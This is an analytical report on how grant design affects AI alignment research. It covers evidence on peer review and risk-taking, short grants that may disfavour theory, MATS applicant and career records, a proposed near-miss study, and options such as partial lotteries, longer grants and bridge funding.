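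The largest test covers 103,164 periods of NIH funding. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) judged how risky each grant was from the papers it produced, then checked whether the NIH renewed it. They measured risk in four ways: whether the papers' success varied widely, whether they displaced earlier work, whether they departed from the scientist's past topics, and whether they differed from what others in the field were studying. Depending on the measure, the NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants 4 to 11 percentage points less often than the safest tenth, of which it renewed roughly 45%. The gap was larger for inexperienced investigators.

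But grants on newer topics were more likely to be renewed, which seems to contradict the other studies. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that novelty and risk are different things, since a new topic can offer plenty of easy results. In alignment, interpretability may be such a topic. A funder could support a lot of young, fashionable research and still reject projects that are likely to fail.

Reviewers may focus too much on a proposal's weaknesses. *Peer review* (Gallo and Schmaling, 2022) found that in mock evaluations, the risks reviewers saw in a proposal predicted its score better than its strengths did. The reviewers' own tolerance for risk made no difference, so choosing more risk-tolerant reviewers might not help.

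*Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 R01 grants and found that those with better review scores produced better results, even after accounting for the applicant's record and institution. The study covered only grants that the NIH had funded, so it can't show how many good ideas the NIH rejected.

The best evidence that researchers adapt to funders comes from the European Research Council, which set out to fund high-risk, high-gain research. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) found that early-career researchers who won its grants later did more risky work than those who lost at the second stage, partly because the losers cut back on it. They cautiously suggest that the losers had learned that risk goes unrewarded. If so, a rejection without reasons can change what people study even when risk was not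 the reason for it.

Scientists often say they adapt their research to funders. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of researchers supported by Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme for Covid-19 research, in which 78% said they would have changed their research significantly if funding agencies hadn't constrained them. Some would have pursued more ambitious programmes, and others would have changed topic or tested ideas that colleagues thought unlikely to work. These answers are hypothetical and may overstate how boldly the researchers would have acted.

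### Which directions do alignment funders prefer?

In 2024, staff at MATS reported that funders of independent alignment researchers had plenty of talented applicants. The funders wanted more proposals within a few promising existing directions, such as those in Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals or the agendas of MATS's mentors, and fewer speculative new agendas. MATS also saw few opportunities for people doing theoretical work unconnected to current AI systems.

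In an online discussion of these findings, a critic argued that such preferences are self-reinforcing. Few young people try to start an agenda from scratch because nobody seems willing to pay for three years of open-ended thinking. Funders then see few good applicants for such work and conclude there is little to fund. Another commenter imagined a field with 10,000 interpretability researchers and ten people working on the mathematical foundations of agency. Most of the jobs, funding and ideas for further projects would be in interpretability, whether or not it was the better approach.

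A MATS staff member who also awarded grants for Manifund replied that money might not be enough. Young researchers with a stipend but no plan might still lack mentors, access to advanced models, or any way to tell whether they were making progress. A funder with this view might have no objection to open-ended theory but still reject a proposal for it because of the applicant's circumstances.

Several recent funding calls name the same research directions. According to Manifund, Schmidt Sciences ran a call for interpretability in 2026. The data company Mercor's new $5 million safety fund and AI Forge, a US government programme for universities, both list interpretability and research on controlling AI systems. Such lists make funders' interests less opaque, but they also make it easier for applicants to choose topics to match.

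Apart Research, the nonprofit that nearly ran out of money in 2025, said at the time that it could have attracted funding more easily by working more on popular agendas with open calls. It chose not to, saying this would have defeated its purpose of exploring neglected agendas. It also thought that organisations with a single technical agenda found it easier to raise money. Its own shortfall is weak evidence for this, because it mainly lacked money for running costs, not research projects.

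Grantmakers' own backgrounds may also affect what they support. One critic, who built up an AI policy advocacy group, counted about four people with academic-style backgrounds on AI safety grantmaking teams for every one from political advocacy, and estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. The critic suggests that grantmakers may be more comfortable judging research, or friendlier with researchers. But a field full of researchers will also produce grantmakers who used to be researchers, so the two ratios would be similar even if nobody was biased. The critic's group had also depended on donors of this kind. The argument is about policy work, and applying it to alignment would require knowing how many grantmakers had worked on theory and how many on experiments.

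### Do short grants favour quick experiments?

A grant of a few months could discourage slow research even if the funder had no preference between topics. Suppose a researcher can spend two years on either one theory project, with a 30% chance of earning 10 points, or four six-month experiments, each with a 60% chance of earning 1 point. Grants last six months, and an unfinished project earns nothing.

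| Chance of each renewal | Average value of the theory project | Average value of the experiments | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 2.4 | Theory |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.1 | Theory |
| 80% | 1.5 | 1.8 | Experiments |

The theory project needs three renewals before it produces anything, while the first experiment needs none. If the funder renewed grants only for researchers who had finished something, the theorist would lose theirs after six months and the project would be worth nothing. In practice, though, theorists often have partial results to show, and a funder who understands the work can renew their grants on that basis.

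Grants open to newcomers tend to be short. MATS extensions last six or twelve months, and Manifund gives the same range for BlueDot's Seed Grants, which support new projects. One participant in the 2024 discussion thought conceptual alignment research took about ten times as long to get going as other work. Participants also agreed that Refine, a programme meant to help people develop new alignment approaches, had been too short.

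Academic careers offer some indirect evidence that uncertain funding discourages risky research. Franzoni and Veugelers cite studies in which scholars did more novel work and moved further from their earlier topics after getting tenure. Unusual papers also take longer to become highly cited, so a funder that checks citations early will undervalue them. Jon Lorsch, who directs one of the NIH's institutes, says in Nautilus' *Why is biomedical research so conservative* that constant worry about losing funding makes scientists less willing to begin risky work.

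A doctorate, with three to five years of funding, might give a theorist enough time for ambitious work. Some people in the discussion argued that a student with a relaxed supervisor could try two or more ambitious agendas. Others replied that supervisors need students to publish, and doubted that many of the professors on one list of AI safety academics would support open-ended work. One PhD fellowship for AI safety asked for a technical specification of the proposed research, which someone looking for a new approach may be unable to write. Even a long grant can favour familiar work if the application requires a detailed plan.

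None of this directly tests the hypothesis in alignment. A good test would randomly assign grants of different lengths to similar researchers and compare what they worked on. Without one, it is reasonable to think that six-month grants disadvantage slow projects, but not to conclude that they cause most of the field's preference for experiments.

### Other reasons for the same pattern

Experiments on AI models have become popular among people with secure pay too. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, calling the surge in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributing it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. If he is right, funders share responsibility for the surge with a company that pays its researchers salaries. Google DeepMind has since scaled back some of its work in this area, which could shift the field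 again without any change in grants.

AI companies influence which topics researchers work on through hiring and through what they let staff publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, legal and communications staff reviewed papers before release, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Even a newcomer with five years of guaranteed funding has a reason to choose work that such a company will want, if they hope to get a job there.

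Mentors also pass on their research interests. A MATS fellow needs a mentor's endorsement to get an extension, and few mentors will endorse a project they can't judge. Apart's early papers were mostly about interpretability because that was its research director's focus at the time.

Experiments in AI also produce results quickly. A biology or astrophysics student may need a whole six-year doctorate to get something worth publishing, according to Transformer, while AI researchers can learn a good deal from a much shorter experiment. Someone choosing between an experiment that might work next month and a proof that might take three years has good reason to try the experiment first, however they are funded.

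Researchers' choice of agenda also depends on how soon they expect human-level AI. Jacob Hilton, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect it within two years may feel they have no time to write papers. Such people would probably avoid a five-year theory project even with funding for all five years.

Finally, experiments may be more promising than theory. Alignment has no agreed measure of progress that could settle this. Citations would be a poor measure, because more people are likely to read and cite a paper on a crowded topic. Uncertain funding would be a more convincing explanation if researchers on short grants avoided theory more than equally able researchers with permanent jobs.

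### Money for theory and neglected topics

Some funders deliberately support work outside the popular directions. The Alignment Project funded economists and cognitive scientists, as well as work in learning theory, the mathematical study of how machines learn. In one project described by UK AISI, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce. Coefficient's recent AI funding also includes $10 million for an institute that the prize-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up, which shows that a theorist with a strong reputation can raise money.

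Less well-known theorists have fewer options. ILIAD, a small funder of foundational alignment research, has an open call and accepts individuals from outside academia. But it doesn't publish deadlines or grant sizes, and it has taken down an earlier call that included theoretical work on a common type of neural network. The Corrigibility Research Fund gave $132,000 to eight applicants in its first round and has paid another $75,000 in prizes for completed work. The prizes let researchers choose their own methods but don't provide income while they do the work. Together, the grants and prizes total about $207,000, less than 0.02% of what Manifund expects donors to give to AI safety in 2026.

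The GTR AI Safety Fund comes closer to HHMI's approach. It funds people at any career stage instead of set projects, and its founder has committed €50 million over three to seven years. The fund hasn't published the size of its grants, and someone who gets a few months of funding would still face the renewal problem.

Giving budgets to several evaluators could also help unusual work, because an applicant then needs to convince only one of them. SFF's 40 or so early grantmakers each control roughly $400,000 to $500,000. If all of them read a strange proposal and each had an independent 5% chance of liking it, the chance that at least one would fund it would be 87%, compared with 5% if they all thought alike.

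The fifteen people who evaluate applications for Lightcone Commons include Zach Stein-Perlman, who was also a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026; Oliver Habryka and Caleb Parikh, who used to manage the Long-Term Future Fund; and Lowe Lundin, who runs its successor. If these four find a theorist unconvincing, several funds could turn that theorist down for the same reason.

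## What do the records of alignment researchers show?

Most people who complete an AI safety fellowship are still working in the field at follow-up. The records don't show how secure their work is or what happened to rejected applicants. Much of the evidence comes from MATS, which has an interest in showing good results but has published a lot of detail.

### Who applies?

MATS received 2,203 applications for its tenth cohort, in summer 2026. Of the 1,373 applicants with a recorded gender, 31% were women, up from 24% in the seventh cohort, which began in winter 2024–25. MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women met mentors' standards over the four cohorts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gender gap therefore arises before mentors choose applicants. Vague criteria and insecure pay may contribute to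 it, but so may the small number of women who study computer science.

Most people already working in alignment seem to be men. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) gives the share of men among about 125 respondents as 84% in one place and roughly nine in ten in another. Most respondents were under 30. As a group, they scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, which Berg and colleagues link to risk aversion. This is weak evidence against the idea that uncertain funding has filled the field with people who enjoy risk, because neuroticism is a poor guide to how much risk people take with their income and nearly all the respondents were volunteers from one online forum.

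The median MATS fellow is 27, according to Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the programme. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an early 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd said that about 20% of fellows had no bachelor's degree and 15% had a PhD. The oldest fellow in a recent cohort was between 55 and 60.

MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28% between the sixth and ninth cohorts, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%. For most of the period, then, its figures contradict its conclusion that applicants are becoming less formally qualified. The figures for the tenth cohort add up to only 75%, so they can't show whether applicants' qualifications kept rising.

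The applications also provide some evidence about interest in theory, which short grants may discourage. About 31% of the 2026 applicants chose the theory track, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Of these, 5.2% received an offer, compared with 6.4% of those who chose the empirical track. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of those counted under theory may have joined an experimental project. Still, there is no sign in these figures that newcomers have lost interest in theory.

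There are almost no data on applicants' finances. The closest is a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, in which 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. We can learn little from this about people who couldn't afford to apply, because every respondent had already taken part. One respondent had since tried living on short grants and found it too stressful.

MATS doesn't break down its applicants by country in these analyses. Of the 16 fellows who replied to its survey at the end of the 2024 extension, between 30% and 50% raised worries about visas or location, and a similar share worried about funding and stability.

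### Where do fellows go?

The widest record is *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, for which Christopher Clay collected the profiles of 647 current fellows and alumni of nine programmes. About a third came from MATS. Some of the other programmes train people for policy or journalism, so the results cover AI safety more broadly, not just alignment research. MATS has also surveyed its own alumni twice and followed up one group of fellows after their extension.

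| Record | Who is in it | What they were doing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay's profiles | 647 people from nine programmes | About 80% worked in AI safety | Covers only people who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn |
| MATS alumni survey, 2024 | 72 people from the first four programmes | 49% employed or interning in alignment, 29% researching independently | More than half of alumni didn't reply |
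| MATS extension, 2024 | 18 of 36 fellows, five months later | 33% researching independently, 22% in PhDs, 17% without paid work | Very small |
| MATS alumni survey, 2025 | 123 people, of whom MATS analysed 106 | 46% had received funding since MATS | Successful alumni were probably more likely to reply |

In Clay's data, 21.5% of people had done at least one other fellowship, and 11.1% had done one afterwards. The share who did another afterwards was 6.9% for MATS and ranged from zero for two of the smallest programmes to 20.2% for ERA, another research fellowship. The overall figures are probably too low, because people are less likely to list a less prestigious fellowship and some hadn't yet finished their first.

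Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of people took another fellowship, since none of the nine programmes is meant to be much more advanced than the others. A commenter disagreed, arguing that some people need six months of paid training instead of three. The data fit both views, because they don't show whether people who took a second fellowship had turned down a job or failed to find one.

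The 80% figure is much rougher than the others. Clay used AI tools to extract the data, decided case by case who counted as working in AI safety, and described the result as only a rough indication.

When the 2025 survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The survey is less useful on employers, because its table lists up to 100% of a cohort as working at leading AI companies. That is hard to reconcile with MATS's own summary that 50% to 80% or more worked at AI safety organisations.

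### Does 80% mean stable careers?

MATS also reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, out of 446 fellows by early 2026. In the podcast interview, Kidd first said these alumni had permanent jobs, then explained that some were independent researchers living on grants. About 75% of fellows join MATS's extension, and the figure also depends on how MATS counts those still in it.

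One critic argues that the 80% may largely be people moving between temporary posts, as postdocs do. This view gets some support from the 2024 survey, where more than a third of the 78% working on alignment were doing so independently. If that proportion still held, about 30% of all alumni would be working independently and 50% would have an employer. The independent share may well have fallen since, because the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) cut back its grants while employers grew.

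The critic also cites a forecast of 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the whole field had about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them in technical roles. But if every fellowship place were full-time and lasted twelve weeks, together they would provide only as much work as 460 to 580 year-round jobs. Many are part-time, which lowers the total, but this is still a lot of temporary work for a field of this size.

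In the 2025 survey, 90% of responding alumni from the fourth and fifth MATS cohorts had received funding after the program, compared with 21% from the eighth. This could mean that fewer people now depend on grants, but it is also likely that earlier fellows received more grants because they had had more time to win one and usually needed one to join the extension. In 2024, MATS required extension fellows to find their own funding, generally from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. MATS now pays for the extension, so fellows don't have to apply to an outside funder, but the money still comes from donors and still runs out.

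Most fellows in the 2024 extension hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to and succeeded within five months. One person did join such a company, in a technical job outside safety. Three of the 18 fellows had no paid work. Because the group was so small, the true share without paid work among similar fellows could be anywhere from about 4% to 41%. Kidd more recently reported that 98% of alumni are employed in some capacity, but that figure covers all cohorts, including people who finished years ago.

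Many of these people haven't been in the field long enough to have had a stable career. In Berg and colleagues' survey, only about 40% of alignment researchers had been involved for two years or more. Settling the disagreement would require asking the same people every year who pays them and when their contract ends. A single count of who is still in the field would be 80% whether those people had permanent jobs or were all on their third six-month grant.

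### What employers want

Steadier grants wouldn't necessarily lead to jobs. When MATS interviewed employers and funders in late 2025, many organisations had money but too few supervisors to take on juniors who needed much guidance, so they hired only people who could work almost independently from the start. They put the most trust in having worked with a candidate themselves, or in a strong reference from a colleague who had.

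A fellowship gives newcomers a chance to earn such a reference. But some organisations thought that a three-month project was too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. If so, a fellow who loses funding after three months may have to look for a job before they can show that they work well independently.

The number of applicants also seems to be growing faster than the number of jobs. In the podcast interview, Kidd estimated that the field was growing by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70%. Growth of 25% would add about 150 posts to the 600 technical posts estimated in 2025. MATS alone now runs three cohorts a year, which would total almost 380 fellows if each were the size of its summer 2026 cohort.

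This comparison probably overstates the shortage, because jobs also open up when people leave, some fellows already have a job to return to, and funding has risen sharply since 2025. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that FAR.AI was doubling.

The organisations interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Experienced engineers were better at spotting bad AI-written code, which juniors often accepted. Most of the technical organisations also expected people who can start new research agendas to become more valuable within two years. A newcomer who takes a series of short grants to run quick experiments may therefore be building the skills employers will want least.

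MATS chose whom to interview and trains people for these employers, so it benefits if they say they lack good candidates. But others in the field share this view. One commenter in the 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* calls talent, rather than funding, the field's main constraint. Another says that most fellowships act as internships for the AI companies, and that this is fine but not enough.

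### AI companies as the outside option

Grant-funded alignment researchers have less job security than the biomedical scientists in the studies of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), but they often have better alternatives. An NIH R01 grant usually lasts four or five years, while a MATS extension lasts at most one year. Independent researchers and nonprofit staff can't get tenure. But many employers hire people who can train and test AI models, and some of those employers also want alignment research.

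| Position | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| MATS extension | About $92,000 |
| Research scientist at FAR.AI | $100,000–170,000 |
| Most jobs at METR | Over $300,000 |
| Junior engineer at a leading AI company | About $350,000 |

The first figure is MATS's monthly rate for its winter 2027 cohort, multiplied by twelve. The others are Kidd's estimates from The Cognitive Revolution interview. Kidd thought that FAR.AI might have raised its pay since, and that safety researchers at the leading companies earned as much as other staff there.

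Given this pay gap, researchers who leave grant funding may often be joining a company rather than leaving alignment. The NIH studies counted people as lost if they had no US earnings or never applied to the NIH again. Applied to alignment grants, the second measure would wrongly count a researcher who moved from an LTFF grant to Anthropic's alignment team as having dropped out.

Some people move to companies and stop working on safety. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the people in the dataset, or about 30, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. In the 2024 MATS survey, 1.4% of respondents were working on making AI more capable, and two alumni who answered later chose the same category. The survey may understate this share, because people who had left safety work had less reason to respond.

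The companies are a realistic alternative for only some researchers. According to the hiring interviews, they fill most jobs building safety measures into products with their own engineers, though they consider outsiders for research. At least 60% of the fellows surveyed at the end of the 2024 extension worried about the technical experience that employers required. A theorist who has never worked as an engineer may therefore have few alternatives when a grant ends, while a colleague who builds software for experiments can choose between several offers.

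Company hiring makes it hard to study independent researchers. If companies hire away many of the people with the most marketable skills, those still living on grants will include some who value their freedom and others who couldn't get an offer. Comparing their work with that of company researchers would therefore give only weak evidence of how grants affect research.

### One person's exit

In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, Moehn (2020) describes a four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher from Kagoshima, in southern Japan. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano paid for nine months of the work in 2019 and early 2020. Moehn had settled on $5,000 a month, which also had to cover social insurance and savings for periods without work. When this funding ended, Moehn applied unsuccessfully to the LTFF and another fund. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers work on research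 projects in teams, accepted Moehn and chose his proposal for one of the teams, but he couldn't find money to live on during the camp. Moehn decided to go back to software work.

Moehn calls funding the main requirement, since it makes everything else possible, but also lists many other problems. Moehn's results weren't strong enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and Moehn hadn't built good enough relationships with people who could have convinced the funds. Moehn had a bachelor's degree and knew too little mathematics and machine learning, had moved between research areas, and had wasted time. For family reasons, Moehn didn't want to move to a city with more alignment researchers. Moehn also found software development more satisfying, because it is clear when a program works.

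Moehn kept some ties to the field, and within a year was coordinating applications for a later AI Safety Camp. A later comment, apparently by Moehn, refers to projects "we're sponsoring" through an organisation called Ashgro, and some of those projects appear among the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations. A survey in March 2020 would have recorded Moehn as leaving the field because of a refused grant, but one a few years later might have counted Moehn as working in it.

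### What happens to the people who are turned down?

No one seems to have systematically tracked what happens to rejected alignment applicants. The best clue is how many apply again. In 2026, 567 MATS applicants had applied before, according to the program's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them as people they might take, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants.

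This doesn't show that reapplying improves anyone's chances by that much. People who came close the first time may be more likely to reapply, and others may reapply only once they have something new to show. MATS asked whether people had applied before, but not when or how far they had got.

Most rejected applicants don't seem to reapply the following year. The four previous cohorts drew about 4,800 applications. Even if a quarter of these were repeat applications, fewer than one in six of the people who had applied did so again in 2026. Some had been accepted, and others may have found jobs or joined another programme. When MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, roughly two to three times its recent rate, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find better options.

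The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours has tried to reach a wider group. Its *Fill out this census* invited everyone interested in working on AI risks to take part, whether or not they had a job in the field. If 80,000 Hours surveyed the same people each year, it could follow some who considered alignment and chose something else, but people who have lost interest are unlikely to keep filling in the form.

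### A near-miss study for alignment

Nobody appears to have published a near-miss study of alignment applicants, but MATS already stores much of the information needed for one.

MATS uses a score cutoff to decide which applicants mentors will see, but passing it made almost no difference to the applicants closest to it. Mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the normal way, according to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*. MATS also advanced some applicants who scored below the cutoff. A study of applicants just above and just below the cutoff would mostly compare two groups who didn't get a fellowship.

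The mentors' rankings are a better choice. In 2026 mentors ranked 189 applicants, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. For each mentor, a researcher could compare the lowest-ranked applicants who received offers with the highest-ranked on the waiting list. These groups are probably similar, because applications are a poor guide to how well people will do. In MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated their fellows.

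Some people on the waiting list will get a place later, and some with offers will decline. The researcher should still keep everyone in the group the first decision put them in. Otherwise, the people who were keenest or had the fewest alternatives would end up in the accepted group, and the groups would no longer be alike.

One, two and three years later, the study would record each person's employer, type of work, research topic, source of income, contract end date and any further applications. It should count safety work at a company separately from other work there. Public profiles and papers would provide some of this information for everyone, including people MATS rejected, who are less likely to answer its surveys. To test whether rejection does more harm to people without savings, the researcher would also need to ask applicants how many months they could live without pay, and selectors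 shouldn't see the answers.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Let p₁ be the share of narrow winners still in AI safety and p₂ the share of near misses. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This assumes that people just above and just below the line are equally good. If higher-ranked applicants are better, the researcher has to separate the effect of an offer from the effect of rank, which is hard because the two are correlated. When applicants are spread evenly around the line and outcomes improve steadily with rank, the squared correlation between having an offer and rank is 0.75, so the study needs 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 times as many people.

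| Still in AI safety: narrow winners and near misses | Needed in each group, if rank doesn't matter | Needed in each group, adjusting for rank |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 80 | 310 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 1,160 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 4,360 |

With 63 people on each cohort's waiting list, MATS could detect a 20-point difference with two cohorts in the simple case, or five after adjusting for rank. Detecting a 10-point difference would take five cohorts in the simple case and nineteen after adjusting for rank, which would take more than six years even at three cohorts a year. The NIH study of early setbacks had about 600 people in each group. To test whether savings matter, by detecting a drop after refusal that is 20 points larger for people without savings than for people with them, each group would need to be about four times as large as for a 20-point effect overall.

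Several programmes would therefore have to pool their records to detect a small or moderate effect. A MATS fellowship provides a mentor, an office and colleagues as well as money, so losing one could have a much larger effect than losing a grant. BlueDot's career transition grants would be a better test of the effect of money alone, if BlueDot keeps scores or rankings for the applicants it rejects.

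The researchers might not have to wait years for results. MATS has application records going back to its sixth cohort, in 2024. If it also kept the mentors' rankings of those applicants, someone could look up now what the people who just missed a place went on to do.

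## Which ways of giving grants change who enters?

The best evidence that a grant's design can change who applies comes from a British grant lottery. Longer grants may attract more cautious researchers, though the evidence for that is a survey of professors. Most figures so far on fast grants, open review and pooled rounds are about speed and money, not who entered the field.

### Partial lotteries

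In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and a random draw decides among the rest. This could encourage people to apply who expect reviewers to prefer better-known applicants. The European Research Council, the Volkswagen Foundation and many other funders have adopted partial lotteries, according to *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026).

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, began using a lottery in 2022 to award its small research grants of £10,000. Its fellows check each application for quality, and about 60% pass and enter the draw. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. The mix of applicants also changed. The last row of the table comes from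 Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), which gave interim figures a few months earlier.

| Group | Share of applications, before and after | Share of awards, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13%, 19% | 11%, 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3%, 4% | 2%, 3% |
| All non-white researchers | 25%, 35% | 19%, 34% |

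Much of the change in awards came from the change in applications. If Asian applicants' success rate relative to everyone else's had not changed after the lottery began, their share of awards would still have risen from 11% to about 16%. By the same calculation, the change in applications accounts for a little over half of the rise for all non-white applicants. The Academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, told Times Higher Education that he hadn't expected this, and he thought the lottery had sent a signal to people who used to rule themselves out.

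Applications might have changed even without a lottery, so Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025, *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…*) used data from two Academy fellowships as well as the small grants. They found that the switch brought in about 500 more applicants a year, with an especially large rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. Their conference abstract gives no margins of error, and Emond works for the Academy.

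In 2022 the British Academy said that the lottery system would also let it give applicants some feedback for the first time, to help them decide whether to reapply. Some of the extra applications may therefore come from people who passed the quality check, lost the draw and tried again. Reapplying gave them a good chance of winning. *Grantmaking in the AI age* (2026), published online by the grant software company SmartyGrants, puts the overall success rate at 27%. If 60% of applications pass the check, each one in the draw has about a 45% chance, and someone who passes every time has an 83% chance of winning at least once in three rounds.

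The lottery seems to have done less for people at less prominent universities. The Academy says the number of applications from outside Oxford, Cambridge and London didn't change, but it probably means the share, since the total nearly doubled. The share of awards going outside those three cities rose only from 85% to 87%.

A second British trial had weaker results. NERC (2025), the UK's funder of environmental research, found that disabled, female and non-white applicants did worse under both its lottery scheme and the schemes before it. A draw can't correct for bias in the quality check that comes before it. The lottery scheme looked slightly less biased, but the difference was small and depended heavily on which names were drawn.

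Lotteries can also treat good applicants badly. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a draw among everyone above a threshold may fund a weak proposal over a clearly stronger one. In the Academy's scheme, a proposal just above the threshold has a 45% chance and one just below it has none, although a different reviewer might have reversed the two. *Smooth Partial Lotteries* proposes making the chance of funding rise gradually with the score. For instance, if the chance rose steadily from zero at a score of 60 to 100% at 90, one extra point would never change an applicant's chance by more than about 3 percentage points.

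A grant of £10,000 isn't enough to live on, and most of the Academy's winners belong to a university or another institution. An alignment researcher with no employer depends more on a grant. A lottery could suit first grants, where the funder knows little about the applicants and can't rank them well. It would be a bad way to decide renewals, because researchers who had done good work could lose their income by chance.

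### Feedback without a lottery

Shah also said that early-career academics liked being able to tell their universities they had passed the quality test and missed out only in the draw. This anecdotal evidence shows that the system made rejection easier to accept, but not that it changed who applied. A funder doesn't need a lottery to tell applicants whether they met its standard.

According to Manifund, reviewers for grantmaking.ai endorsed 91 of the 581 applications in its 2026 round, and 33 received funding. If all the winners came from the endorsed group, an endorsed applicant had a 36% chance and everyone else had none. A rejected applicant deciding whether to try another funder would find it far more useful to know whether reviewers had endorsed their application than to know the overall success rate of 5.7%.

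Funders can also give all rejected applicants a single explanation. ACX Grants, a programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) told the other 612 that many had great ideas but were rejected because nobody could evaluate them in enough depth, because of conflicts of interest, or because the money ran out. This one-paragraph explanation may have reassured people, but none of them could tell which reason applied to them.

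A published success rate of 6% may deter weak applicants and also good ones who underestimate themselves. In the experiments on job adverts, more qualified women applied when the advert gave a clear standard they could compare themselves with. A funder that publishes a low success rate should probably publish its minimum standard beside it.

### Longer grants

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, showed each of 4,175 American professors an imaginary grant and asked how large a longer grant would have to be for them to like it equally. On average, they would give up about $57,000, or 7% of the money, for one more year to spend the rest. By the same estimates, a professor offered $300,000 over three years would accept about $243,000 over six.

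Professors therefore value a grant's length much less than its size, but most of them have a salary with or without a grant. In the survey, only about $25,000 of their average $157,000 salary came from grants. For an independent researcher, an extra year of funding usually means an extra year of pay, so the survey probably understates how much newcomers would value longer grants.

Myers and Tham also combined five traits, including age, risk tolerance and ability to raise other money, into one score. The fifth of professors with the lowest scores would give up $71,000 for a grant that lasted a year longer, while the highest fifth would give up only $44,000. Longer, smaller grants might therefore attract more young, cautious people with few other sources of funding. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably affects who applies more than how they work afterwards. The choices were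 hypothetical, and only about 3% of the professors they emailed completed the survey.

In another part of the survey, professors said how a grant would change their research. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks only if they had tenure. The Howard Hughes scientists, who did bolder work on long funding, also had university posts. A three-year grant may not free a newcomer to try something risky if they will need to impress an employer when it ends.

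One institute of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried this trade in 2015. Its new grants lasted about 30% longer than the usual ones and paid 10–20% less in total. Some researchers welcomed the stability, while others feared they would have to lay people off.

Longer grants also leave room for fewer new people. A funder with $2.4 million a year, for example, could support 30 researchers at a time if each cost $80,000 a year.

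| Policy | New people funded each year | What they can count on |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month grants, no renewals | 60 | Six months |
| Two-year grants | 15 | Two years |
| Six-month trials, then two-year grants for half | 20 | Six months, then an even chance of two more years |

The first policy gives the most people a chance, but someone with a family may not leave a job for it. The second offers more security, but the funder has to choose 15 people before it has much evidence of what they can do. The third lets the funder see six months of work before making a long commitment. Newcomers still face a risk, but they know how large it is and when it will be resolved.

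A long grant is also dependable only if the funder can keep paying it. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose around 80% of their value within two years. One commenter on a draft reported an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's main donors, have a lot invested in AI. A funder can protect its grantees by setting aside the cash for all three years when it awards a three-year grant. That leaves less for new applicants now, but the grantees' funding won't depend on share prices.

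### Bridge money

Bridge funding covers the gap between one grant and the next. It costs very little when a renewal is certain but the payment is late, because the funder can deduct the advance from the new grant. The study of late NIH renewals suggests that advances large enough to pay salaries would keep some junior researchers from leaving.

Bridge funding costs more when the funder refuses a renewal, because no later grant repays it. The NIH has used an award called the R56 to give a year or two of support to some applicants who scored just outside the funding line. An alignment funder could spend less by offering three months. If it gave 100 one-year grants at $7,680 a month, the rate MATS pays in its extension, and refused 20 renewals, paying those 20 people for three more months would cost about $460,000, or 5% of what it spent on the original grants.

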